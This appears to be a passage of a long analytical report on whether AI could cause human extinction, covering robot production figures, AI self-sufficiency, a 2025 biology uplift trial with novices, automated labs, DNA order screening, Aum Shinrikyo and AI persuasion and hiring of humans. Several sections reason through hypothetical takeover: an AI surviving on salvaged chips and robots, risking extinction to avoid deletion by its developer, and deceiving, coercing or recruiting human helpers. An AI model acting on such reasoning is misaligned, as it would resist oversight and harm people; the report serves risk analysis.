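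Lee's other doubt is about *tacit knowledge*, workers' unwritten know-how. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra answers that companies will have trained AI on this knowledge before AI has to manage without people, because automating the work is profitable. She adds that AI may also become good enough at learning that it could start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

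Collier and Cotra pointed out that demand for AI chips exceeds what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the advanced ones, can produce, and that attempts to build factories in America run short of trained staff. Lee agreed that more factories would be profitable but wasn't sure that workers were the bottleneck. He supposed that manufacturers had already automated most of the routine tasks and that the remaining workers were there to fix things that broke.

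Collier then asked about the supply chain behind the chips. The machines that make them contain thousands of components, and nobody has much reason to automate the production of each one. Suppose a supply chain has 1,000 essential tasks, and each has a 99.9% chance of being one that robots can do unaided. If the tasks are independent, the chance that robots can do all of them is only about 37%. Cotra in effect denies that they are independent. AI learned coding, conversation and essay writing at around the same time, by training on a very broad range of text, and she expects general-purpose robots to learn physical tasks in the same way. If they do, the last tasks might be little harder for them than the first.

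### How many people an AI would still need

Lee expects companies to automate 95% or 99% of a job and hire a person for the rest. Bolting a simple robot to the floor and having someone carry parts to it is usually cheaper than buying a robot that can walk. Such an industry might need very few workers relative to its output and still stop completely without them.

Cotra makes the same point in a later essay in Planned Obsolescence. She writes that removing all the people from any major sector of the economy would cut its output by 100%, and that this has always been true. A combine harvester greatly increases what a farmer can produce, but it produces nothing without farmers. She uses *adequacy* for the point at which machines could just barely produce something by themselves. At *parity*, losing the machines would slow a sector down more than losing the people. At *supremacy*, output would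 rise if the people left, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer.

She applies these milestones to AI research and to AI production, the whole physical supply chain that makes and powers AI. AI research may already be close to adequacy. She expects it to get there in the next couple of years, reach parity a couple of years later, and reach supremacy within another year. The resulting AIs would learn physical skills from much less data, and production would then depend mainly on deploying AI widely enough and building enough robots. Barely self-sufficient AI corresponds roughly to adequacy in production. She thinks that by supremacy, every country would rely on an automated military and AI could easily take over the world if it wanted to.

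People might not notice when AI reached adequacy, because no company would hand its work over to machines that could barely do it. Cotra expects a period in which people still do odd jobs throughout the supply chain and nobody knows how replaceable they are.

For policy, Cotra prefers weaker milestones based on how many people a population of AIs would still need and how skilled those people would have to be. She asked Lee about an AI population that relied on a thousand unskilled people wearing cameras and earpieces and following the AI's instructions. Lee agreed that AI could run such a society a decade or more before robots could do everything, if the people tolerated it, but he thought it would take tens of millions of them. Cotra suggested that millions of robots might do most of the physical work and leave only thousands of jobs for people. Lee disagreed because the remaining jobs would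 be scattered. If the AIs needed something from a mine in Chile, for example, someone would have to be there to do the 1% of the work that the robots couldn't.

An AI with enough skill could make do with untrained people by instructing them through earpieces. But if mines, cables and power stations still occasionally needed people to work on them, even a brilliant AI would need people in a great many places.

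Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain, recording what people and machines do at each step, and to track how many humans could die without affecting the AIs. The number of essential people matters a lot because an AI could more easily find a thousand willing people, or force a thousand to work, than a million. Nobody knows how many people are essential, and her figure of tens of millions is a guess.

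### How many robots there are

Factories worldwide had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than the year before, according to the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026). At that rate the number doubles in about eight years. Factories installed just over 600,000 robots in 2025, and the IFR expects them to install 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, according to Yeni Şafak's *Global industrial robot stock crosses 5 million mark*. About three quarters of the new robots move materials, tend machines, weld or solder. Shipments of service robots for professional use are growing faster, up 24% in 2025 to almost 250,000, according to the IFR's *117,000 Transport and logistics’ robots lead as top application* (2026).

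These robots work alongside a much larger number of people. In 2024, Western Europe had 267 robots for every 10,000 employees and Asia had 131, according to *IFR reports robot density increase across Europe, Asia, and the Americas* (Demaitre, 2026). The ratio doesn't measure how much of the work the robots do, but it shows that the average factory is far from running without people.

Humanoid robots are far rarer, but their numbers are growing much faster. Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) put shipments in the first half of 2026 at just over 22,000 and forecast more than 50,000 for the whole year. Another research firm, Smart Analytics Global, counted 19,100 in the same six months, up from 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026).

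Chinese industry groups give much higher figures. One claims that Chinese companies alone shipped over 30,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and another says over 40,000 (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The figures differ partly because companies disagree about what counts as a humanoid. Unitree, the best-known maker, complains that its rival Agibot counts robots with wheels (El Diario Web, *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año*, 2026). About 20,000 seems the safest figure for the half-year, since two research firms that don't sell robots came close to it.

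Few of these humanoids do work that would keep a power station running. By Counterpoint's figures, a third went to entertainment, 27% to research and collecting training data, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Smart Analytics Global says over 70% went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category might include robots that greet visitors at trade fairs. The IFR found only about 7,000 humanoids sold for industrial and professional use in 2025, and carmakers that try them usually have fewer than ten, according to the Bulgarian site Таралеж, in *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*.

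Smart Analytics Global expects about 60,000 humanoids in 2026 and half a million a year by 2030, which means growth of about 70% a year. IDC (2026), a market research company, also forecasts a little over 510,000 for 2030. Cotra asked Lee to imagine production that doubled every year. If companies make *p* robots in the first year and output doubles annually, the total after *n* years is

p × (2ⁿ − 1).

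Starting from 10,000 a year, the figure Cotra used, the total passes a million in about 7 years and 100 million in a little over 13. The table compares this with starting points closer to the forecasts for 2026.

| Robots made in the first year | Growth in output | Years to a total of 1 million | Years to a total of 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% a year | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| 50,000 | 100% a year | 4.4 | 11.0 |
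| 60,000 | 70% a year | 4.8 | 13.3 |

As long as robot output doubles every year, going from a million robots to 100 million takes less than seven years. A hundredfold disagreement about how many robots an AI needs therefore shifts the date by less than the gap between Cotra's forecast and Lee's. Whether the robots now on sale are the start of that trend matters more. Lee thinks they mostly aren't, because robots that can't do the work an AI needs don't count.

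The table also ignores wear. If output doubles every year and each robot lasts *L* years, the fraction of all robots ever made that still work is

1 − 2^(−L).

If robots lasted a year, half of those built would still be working, and the number in service would reach any given total one year later. If they lasted a week, 1.3% would still be working, and the delay would be about six years. But output cannot double forever, and once it levels off, durability matters far more. Keeping 100 million robots in service would take 10 million new ones a year if each lasts ten years, and 5.2 billion a year if each lasts a week. The weekly figure is extreme, because someone could repair a fault like Lee's worn-out elbow, but an AI that had to replace its robots at anything like that rate would not be self-sufficient.

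Lee and Cotra would both watch how many humanoids companies make and how good they become. Lee would also watch their cost and how easily people can repair them. He thinks rapid growth in humanoids would be the clearest sign that he is wrong. Cotra would also look for progress in robot hands, and would move her forecast later if general-purpose robotics stopped advancing or if automation of any kind stopped spreading through the supply chain. Humanoid shipments have nearly quadrupled in a year, which supports Cotra's view, but the way buyers use the robots still supports Lee's.

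The number of robots can grow without any decision by an AI company. China's plan for 2026 to 2030 puts robotics at the centre of its industry, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026). If the plan succeeds, the world will have many more robots by the end of 2030, even if the AI itself has not changed.

### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

In 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn that AI could cause extinction, wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth falling over dead within the same second. An essay from AI Impacts, a research group, replied that if this happened in a world like the present one, the AI would stop running too. People run the power stations and make the replacement parts. The specialised chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and the supply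 chain for new ones is among the most complicated in the world. Each step depends on a few key companies, and much of the knowledge is in their engineers' heads.

According to the essay, an AI might work out how to do all this for itself, but it could not be confident without trying. People would notice an AI running a trial power grid or chip factory much more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. The AI could instead persuade or enslave the people who have the skills, but there are many of them, spread across the world.

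Automation weakens the argument that people would detect an AI's tests. If Cotra is right that companies will race to automate chip factories and power stations, they will run the trials themselves and publish the results. An AI would not have to test anything in secret, and nobody would see an unstaffed factory as a warning sign if its owners had paid to automate it.

A reader complained that the AI Impacts essay made no effort to think like an AI that wanted to solve these problems. Other critics have done so, and they point out that the AI would not have to keep the economy going, because everything people had made would still be there. An AI about as clever as a great human engineer might run on a few chips and a solar panel, and steer two robots. The robots could collect more chips and panels from nearby houses, along with parts to build more robots. Solar panels last 25 years or more,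 so it would not matter that the grid had failed. The AI could take decades to work out how to make chips, and could use slow, simple methods that would be too expensive for any company.

This argument is strongest for chips, provided that each robot needs only a few. Suppose the AI can find 100 million usable chips, and each lasts five years in use. At one chip per robot, 10,000 robots would use up 2,000 chips a year, so the supply would last until the unused chips degraded in storage. But some people think that controlling a single robot in real time could take 10,000 chips. The same 10,000 robots would then need all 100 million chips at once, and none would be left after about five years.

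The robots themselves are a weaker part of the argument. A machine built out of car parts will probably be less precise than the one that built it, and the work wears out the builder. The robot population can grow if each robot, on average, adds more than one working robot, by building or repairing others, before it breaks down for good. If the average is below one, the population dies out, however clever the AI is. Even with an average above one, a small population can die out by chance. If a line of robots that starts from a single machine has a 50% chance of dying out, ten separate lines have only about a 0.1% chance of all dying out.

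An AI's chance of surviving on salvage depends heavily on what people leave behind. If it had only two crude robots, one accident could end the attempt. It would have a much better chance with tens of thousands of capable humanoid robots, spare parts and a few automated workshops, and the world is moving toward having these. An AI with other options may not need salvage, but salvage means an AI could survive without first automating the whole supply chain.

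An AI that wanted to survive would still be taking a serious risk, which AI Impacts considers unacceptable for an AI with long-term goals. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on the AI's alternatives. Relying on salvage would be foolish if the AI could safely wait for more robots, but a 10% chance of lasting might look better than none if it expected its developer to delete it next month.

### An AI that did not mind shutting down

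AI Impacts accepts that its argument doesn't apply to an AI without long-term goals. It adds that such an AI would also have less reason to kill everyone, since the usual explanation for why an AI would want to is that it needs power and resources to achieve long-term goals. But an AI could have a goal that its survival wouldn't help it achieve, or someone could give it the goal of causing extinction. The essay compares this to murder-suicide, which people do commit.

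Whether an AI would be deterred by fear of shutting down depends on its goals, which are not part of the extinction threshold. An AI that could kill everyone is extinction-capable even if it would stop running a week later. Self-sufficiency is therefore a requirement only if an AI without it would fail to kill everyone.

If an AI could not run without people, whether it would fail to cause human extinction depends on the disaster. It would not need to outlast a disaster like RAND's greenhouse gas scenario, but people would have to keep it running during the years it took to produce the gases.

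In RAND's disease scenario, an AI that wanted to reach the isolated survivors would have to keep going after most of the people who maintained it were dead. Let *E* be how long the AI and its machines could keep working without maintenance by people, and *D* how long they would need to reach the last survivors. An AI that doesn't care what happens to it afterwards needs

E ≥ D,

while an AI that wants to last needs E to have no limit. If D were two years, the AI could ignore quartz mines and chip factories, because its chips would outlast the task. It would need its own power supply, since the grid would probably fail within days or months, and robots that could travel and keep each other in repair for two years.

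This is much easier to meet than Cotra's definition, but still hard. Lee's remark about the mine in Chile also applies to survivors, because they would be scattered over every continent and something would have to go to each place. Most of today's 5 million industrial robots work at a fixed spot on a factory floor, and humanoids that run for a couple of hours on a battery would not get far from a charger. D also depends on what people do, and is longer if communities can hide, move or defend themselves.

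Survivors could outlast the AI only if it is not self-sufficient. They would have to stay alive until its machines stopped working, which might take a few months in a world with few robots and many years in one where robots repair each other.

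## Access to biology laboratories and the 2025 trial with novices

In RAND's disease scenario, someone or something would first have to make the disease. An AI can advise anyone with an internet connection, but making the disease also takes a laboratory. Researchers use *uplift* to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI than with the other resources they already have. AI companies use estimates of uplift to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

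Most studies of uplift in biology have asked people to write plans or answer questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) instead reports on novices who worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. An LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The paper describes the study as the largest and longest randomised trial of its kind.

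### What 153 novices managed

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant kinds of laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The AI group could use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen conversations. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use AI before learning which group they were in.

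Participants worked alone, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a stand-in for a dangerous one. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and let them choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

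Three of the tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person could easily be due to chance.

The AI group did slightly better on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last one in assembling DNA.

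Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues later pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the success rate by about a quarter or more than doubled it. They put the probability that AI helped at all at about 85%. This estimate is weaker evidence than the main result because they decided on the analysis after seeing the completion rates.

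In the pooled model, novices with AI were an estimated 1.3 times as likely as those without it to complete all three core tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. Cubing 1.4 to get 2.7 would be a mistake, because AI helped with some tasks more than others, and people who are good at one task are probably good at the next.

The trial was also too small to provide good evidence against a moderate effect, though it is fairly good evidence against a huge one. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core sequence. At the actual completion rates, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting one that tripled them.

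### Why so few succeeded

Many people will conclude from the result that advice cannot replace hands-on experience, and some of the evidence supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading instructions. Over the weeks, participants with AI came to think it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

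But a lack of dexterity doesn't fully explain the results. The researchers had expected growing cells to be hard, since people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the novices without AI managed it. The AI users had more trouble assembling DNA, for which they needed the models to analyse sequences and recommend materials. The models often got these tasks wrong. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, so it could help users even if they were no more dexterous.

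Some of the novices may also have been bad at using AI. A beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, those who used AI more were no more successful at growing cells, so more practice with a chatbot might not have helped much.

The trial did not measure how much AI would help experts. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, suggests that people with some university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, or extending it to AI connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

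The trial also can't show how much protection comes from not having a laboratory, because the researchers gave every participant a fully equipped one, with a stocked inventory and ready-made DNA fragments. A person with bad intentions would have to obtain all this and then combine separate skills into a complete project, which participants did not have to do. Even a successful project would be a long way from a pandemic. A pandemic would also be unlikely to cause extinction, for the reasons that kept RAND from calling disease a conclusive threat.

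No later trial has settled what newer models would do. The developer Reflection described one trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026). Novices had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous project, using either Reflection's Beam model or a rival model, Kimi K3. They had no laboratory, and nobody tested whether the plans would work. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift, but conceded that the sample was small and contained a significant outlier. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a small, noisy sample leaves the question open, and comparing two AI models with each other doesn't show how either compares with an internet search. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, and those trials should be much more informative.

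According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 study of eight sets of digital tasks relevant to biosecurity found novices with AI 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Earlier studies of written attack plans, one by OpenAI with GPT-4 and one by RAND, had found no significant uplift. The 4.16 measures accuracy and the 1.4 measures task completion, so the exact ratio between them means little. Still, AI seems to help novices more when all the work happens on a screen. A laboratory that people can operate from a screen could therefore make the same AI more useful.

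### Laboratories that do the bench work

In an automated laboratory, robots measure and mix liquids, move samples between instruments and record the results. Some of these are *cloud laboratories*, where a customer designs an experiment and sends the instructions over the internet. In an AI-directed laboratory, a model also chooses the next experiment based on the results of the last one. Contract research organisations also run experiments for customers, but human staff do the bench work.

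The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) progress report says that robotic platforms are speeding up research, and that advances like these give more people the skills and knowledge for high-risk work at low cost. Legis1's summary of a July 2026 Congressional Research Service report says that AI can now run laboratory experiments with minimal human oversight.

*Words to World* (2026), a benchmark for AI models, illustrates the division of labour with a simulated laboratory. The software gives the model a scientific goal, a budget of materials and a list of permitted operations. The model receives camera images and chooses one operation, such as transferring a liquid. The software checks that the operation is allowed, carries it out and reports the result, and the model revises its plan. The software does not reveal the true contents of the containers or which faults will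 occur. If a step only partly works, the model has to look again before retrying. At the end, it must decide whether it has reached the goal.

An AI working in this way has to know which liquid to move and when, but a machine does the moving, and its steadiness doesn't depend on the user's skill. This would remove one of the difficulties novices had in the 2025 trial, but not the problem of choosing the right materials, which the models of the time were bad at. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* reports that AI agents have since outperformed the median human expert on laboratory-automation tasks.

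Simulation leaves out much of what makes work in a real laboratory difficult. Machines jam, supplies run out, and someone has to load, clean and repair the equipment. Today people usually do this work, so a cloud laboratory gives an AI or its user access to the labor of its staff as well as to its robots. The staff could notice a suspicious experiment, but only if they know enough about what the customer is doing.

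An automated laboratory can therefore make an attack easier, because it replaces practical skill, or harder, because the company that runs it can check who its customers are and refuse work. Nobody performs such checks on a person with a private laboratory. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, by Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, describes plans to improve security at automated laboratories and contract research organisations. Sentinel Bio is a non-profit that helped to fund the trial with novices. The UK government adds that automation shifts the danger from physical security towards digital and hardware security. Someone who controls the machines through the network can misuse them without entering the laboratory.

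A model released in 2025 and unchanged since would give a user the same advice in 2027. But the model would be more dangerous if the user could by then send that advice to a laboratory that would carry it out without checking what it was making. In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, a reachable capability would have become a contextual one.

### Who checks orders for DNA

A laboratory also needs materials, such as DNA. Many researchers order DNA from companies that make it to specification, and others print it themselves on benchtop machines. A supplier can screen an order by comparing it with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and by checking that the customer has a legitimate use for it. Screening protects people even if an AI has given the customer excellent advice, unless the AI also helps defeat the screening.

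For years, screening was mostly left to the industry. The US government first issued guidance in 2010, as a voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). (Nucleic acids are DNA and its chemical relative RNA.) A 2024 OSTP framework, published by ASPR, required recipients of federal funding for life sciences research to buy from suppliers that screen. A year later, an executive order directed agencies to revise or replace the framework, and for 18 months it was unclear what would follow.

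The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), which works on nuclear and biological dangers, explains the requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and benchtop machines, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must verify their customers, screen orders with software approved by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must refuse any job that approved software has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under set conditions. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

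The policy's main limit is that it covers only buyers with federal money. Suppliers may screen their private customers too, but the policy doesn't require it. A future administration could also revise it, and NIST's work depends on funding. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays reactions that the journal Science gathered from experts. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but wasn't sure NIST would get the money. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins said screening was only one of many measures, and wanted more spent on preparing for pandemics of any origin.

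National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill, introduced by Senator Tom Cotton in January, that would require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of American companies that make DNA in signing an open letter calling for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The AI companies have an interest in mandatory screening because safety depends less on chatbots refusing to help when DNA suppliers are better at catching dangerous orders.

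Britain had no legal requirement to screen in August, when The Star published *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). It had issued guidance in 2024, and ministers were considering legislation. The European Commission found that national screening rules across the European Union were inconsistent or absent, and proposed a Biotech Act to harmonise them. The act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, but it was still a proposal in April, as the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) noted.

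American screening rules may affect suppliers in other countries before those countries pass their own. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to American customers. This incentive would be weaker for companies that don't sell to the United States.

A rule that orders must be screened also depends on how well the screening works. The Scientist's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* argues that future systems will have to judge what a sequence would do, and in what context, as well as what it resembles. Monrad and colleagues think advances in AI agents may already have made many current screening procedures inadequate unless they are patched further. They are optimistic about fixing this but accept that screening might one day protect people less than they had hoped.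 Their goals for 2030 include having more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers. They also want to stop would-be attackers from finding out which of the remaining suppliers might let an order through, since one careless supplier could fill an order that many others would refuse.

### The same advice with different laboratories and checks

A simple calculation shows how much access and screening can matter. Suppose *N* people attempt a dangerous laboratory project with the help of the same AI. Let *q* be the chance that one of them can use a suitable laboratory, *g* the chance of then getting the materials despite any checks, and *s* the chance of completing the work once they have both. The expected number who complete it is

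N × q × g × s.

The trial gave novices a laboratory and the materials, which is equivalent to setting *q* and *g* to 1, and measured how AI affects *s*. The figures below are invented, with *N* = 10,000.

| | Few laboratories, strict checks | More laboratories, weaker checks | The same, with robots doing the bench work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can use a laboratory (*q*) | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| Gets the materials (*g*) | 10% | 50% | 50% |
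| Completes the work (*s*) | 5% | 5% | 50% |
| Expected number who complete it | 0.5 | 25 | 250 |

The AI gives the same answers in all three columns. Suppose its uplift is 1.4 in the first two, so that only about 3.6% of people with a laboratory and materials would complete the work without the AI. The AI then adds about 0.14 completed projects in the first column and about 7 in the second, so it does 50 times as much harm with the same uplift.

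Real figures would differ from person to person, and most people who ask an AI about biology have no wish to hurt anyone. For a group that already owns a laboratory, *q* is 1, and rules for cloud laboratories would not change that. A developer that tested only the model's answers would give the model the same score in every column.

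## Human helpers and the case of Aum Shinrikyo

In the 1990s, a Japanese religious group called Aum Shinrikyo wanted to bring about the end of the world. It had laboratories, trained scientists and millions of dollars, but it tried to make biological weapons and failed. An AI without a body would lack most of these resources, but it might have been able to provide some of what Aum needed to succeed.

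Such an AI can write, talk, move money and operate machines that are connected to a network. For other physical work it needs people, at least until robots can replace them. People could help willingly, because they share the AI's aim or gave it that aim. Others could help because they are paid, because they have been deceived about what the work is for, or because they are afraid to refuse.

An AI could tell willing helpers its whole plan, but very few people would want to help kill everyone. Paid helpers are much easier to find, but money is no use to people who know they are about to die, so the AI would also have to deceive them. Deceived helpers can't reveal a plan they don't know about, though they may notice that something is wrong. Coerced helpers have a strong reason to go to the police.

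### What Aum attempted

The most detailed account is *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the group, some of them on death row. According to Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the research and wrote *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, nobody seems to have questioned key members in detail about the biological programme before this research.

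Aum began as a yoga studio in the mid-1980s and had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, at first predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers would help avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should hasten it. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the group spent millions of dollars and won very few votes.

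Over the next few years the group repeatedly made and released what it hoped were two biological weapons. As far as anyone knows, they harmed no one. Several members accidentally exposed themselves and were fine. Bleek thinks the weapons most likely failed because the group never obtained a dangerous strain of either organism. Even if it had, he thinks it would have struggled to grow and spread them.

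The group had more success with chemical weapons. It made the nerve agent sarin and released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people, according to Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The subway attack killed twelve and led about six thousand to seek medical attention, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*.

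Aum Shinrikyo improvised the subway attack after hearing that a police raid was coming, according to an interview in Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine. The group had planned a far larger release for later that year, which it hoped would set off a world war. Armies that knew nothing of Asahara's plan would then have done most of the killing. A small group, or an AI, could in principle cause far more deaths this way than it could directly, but only if governments reacted as it hoped.

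### What an AI could have added

Aum's biological programme lacked expertise. The man in charge had done doctoral work on viruses, but the group was trying to grow bacteria, and Danzig said at the report's launch that "you need to have a hands-on feel" for this work. A good AI model could have supplied the part of this expertise that people can write down. The group might also have learned from it that their material was probably harmless, which would have saved them years of wasted effort.

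The group was also badly organised. Bleek describes short attention spans and little patience with technical problems, and Global Security Newswire reports that leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. An AI managing the work could have kept the group focused and asked for evidence that each stage had succeeded. But without its own cameras or instruments, it would have relied on the same leaders who were misleading Asahara.

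An AI could not have supplied the hands-on skill. The trial with novices found little evidence that mid-2025 models made up for the lack of it, although Aum's scientists had more training than those novices and might have gained more from good advice. Advice alone also could not have got the group its materials. Aum avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently because it feared that the police could trace a purchase. A group today would have the same fear and might also face DNA screening.

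Rosenau (2001), in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, took the failure of such a rich and motivated group as a sign that mass killing with biological weapons is very difficult. Bleek agrees that it is harder than people often suggest, but thinks Aum's bungling mattered about as much as the inherent difficulty. If Bleek is right, AI makes Aum's failure less reassuring, because a patient and knowledgeable adviser could help more with bungling than with the inherent difficulty.

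Aum had people, buildings, vehicles, money and a motive, and an AI that only answers questions has none of these. The danger from such an AI therefore depends partly on whether a group like Aum exists when the AI is released. With excellent advice, Aum's leaders could probably have killed many more people than they did, but they couldn't have killed everyone, for the reasons RAND gave about disease and isolated communities.

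### Persuading strangers

An AI that couldn't find an existing group would have to recruit its own helpers. The best recent evidence on how well AI can persuade people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first released in June. Researchers at Oxford, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere ran four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

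In the first three experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, had a text conversation, and rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned people to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a control group that chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and didn't tell them which kind of partner they had. Conversations with a persuader typically lasted 14 minutes.

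The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI moved it 4.6 points more than they did. Forty-three of them then came back for about eight hours of coaching, in which they could practise against the same AI and see what it would have written in their place. After the coaching, the AI still moved opinion 4.1 points more than they did.

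The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it keep its messages as short as the debaters' and reply as slowly as they did. Normally it wrote almost 300 words at a time and replied in under a second, so it could make many more factual claims. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people were bad at telling when their partner was making things up.

The fourth experiment tested whether people would act. After talking to an AI or to one of 18 professional canvassers, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3 pence.

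Giving away 21 pence is very different from joining a murderous plot. The money went to a popular charity, and the persuaders and their audience were strangers who had only a short conversation. The effects also faded. Among the people the researchers reached again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. After four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that repeated conversations might sustain the effects but did not test this.

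Aum's inner circle turned to violence over several years. Bleek writes that smaller crimes made members more willing to commit larger ones, and made it hard to leave because they were already implicated. The experiments can't show whether an AI could build that kind of commitment through a screen, but they suggest it would be good at the early stage of getting strangers to listen. Unlike a human recruiter, it could also talk to thousands of them at once.

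An AI seeking human helpers may gain more from identifying willing people by what they write than from persuading unwilling ones. Suppose one person in a million, or about 8,000 people worldwide, would knowingly help an AI to kill everyone, and one in a thousand of those it approached would tell the authorities. If the AI approached a million people at random, it would find about one helper and cause about a thousand reports. If it could pick out a group in which one person in a thousand would help, it could find a helper by approaching about a thousand people, which would cause about one report.

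### Hiring people

For many tasks, an AI could pay people instead of persuading them. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) hire people directly. According to The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans*, people list their skills and location, and an agent finds them through a software connection, assigns a task, and pays them in cryptocurrency.

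*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, correctly argues that an agent with money is no longer confined to what it can do online. Its examples of the jobs on offer include taking a photograph, attending a meeting, tasting food and surveying a school in Haiti. But its claim that an agent gains all the physical capabilities of the people it hires goes too far, because they can still refuse, do the job badly or call the police.

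It's unclear how much people use the site. RentAHuman reported 539,000 registered workers within two weeks, according to *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026). But *Rent-a-Human* (Landes, 2026) reports that when the site claimed more than 70,000, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Thirty people applied for a $40 job collecting a parcel from a post office, but the job didn't get done. In a profile at Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, the founder claims 500,000 users and $20,000 of monthly revenue after two weeks. That is four cents per user per month, which suggests that few users were doing paid work.

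*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* focuses more on how such markets change recruitment. Criminals usually have to find accomplices through places like dark-web forums or among people they know, which is slow and limits what they can attempt. A market that software can use makes recruiting much easier. The paper compares such a market to the services that pay people to solve the puzzles websites use to keep bots out.

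Such a market would be most useful for finding people who don't know what they are contributing to. Aum relied on people like this. Only about a dozen members personally carried out the attacks and other serious crimes, while ordinary members helped staff its weapons plants, often apparently without knowing what the plants were for. A worker hired for one errand would know even less. But more unusual or dangerous jobs are harder to disguise, and people with the skills to do them are more likely to understand what they are for.

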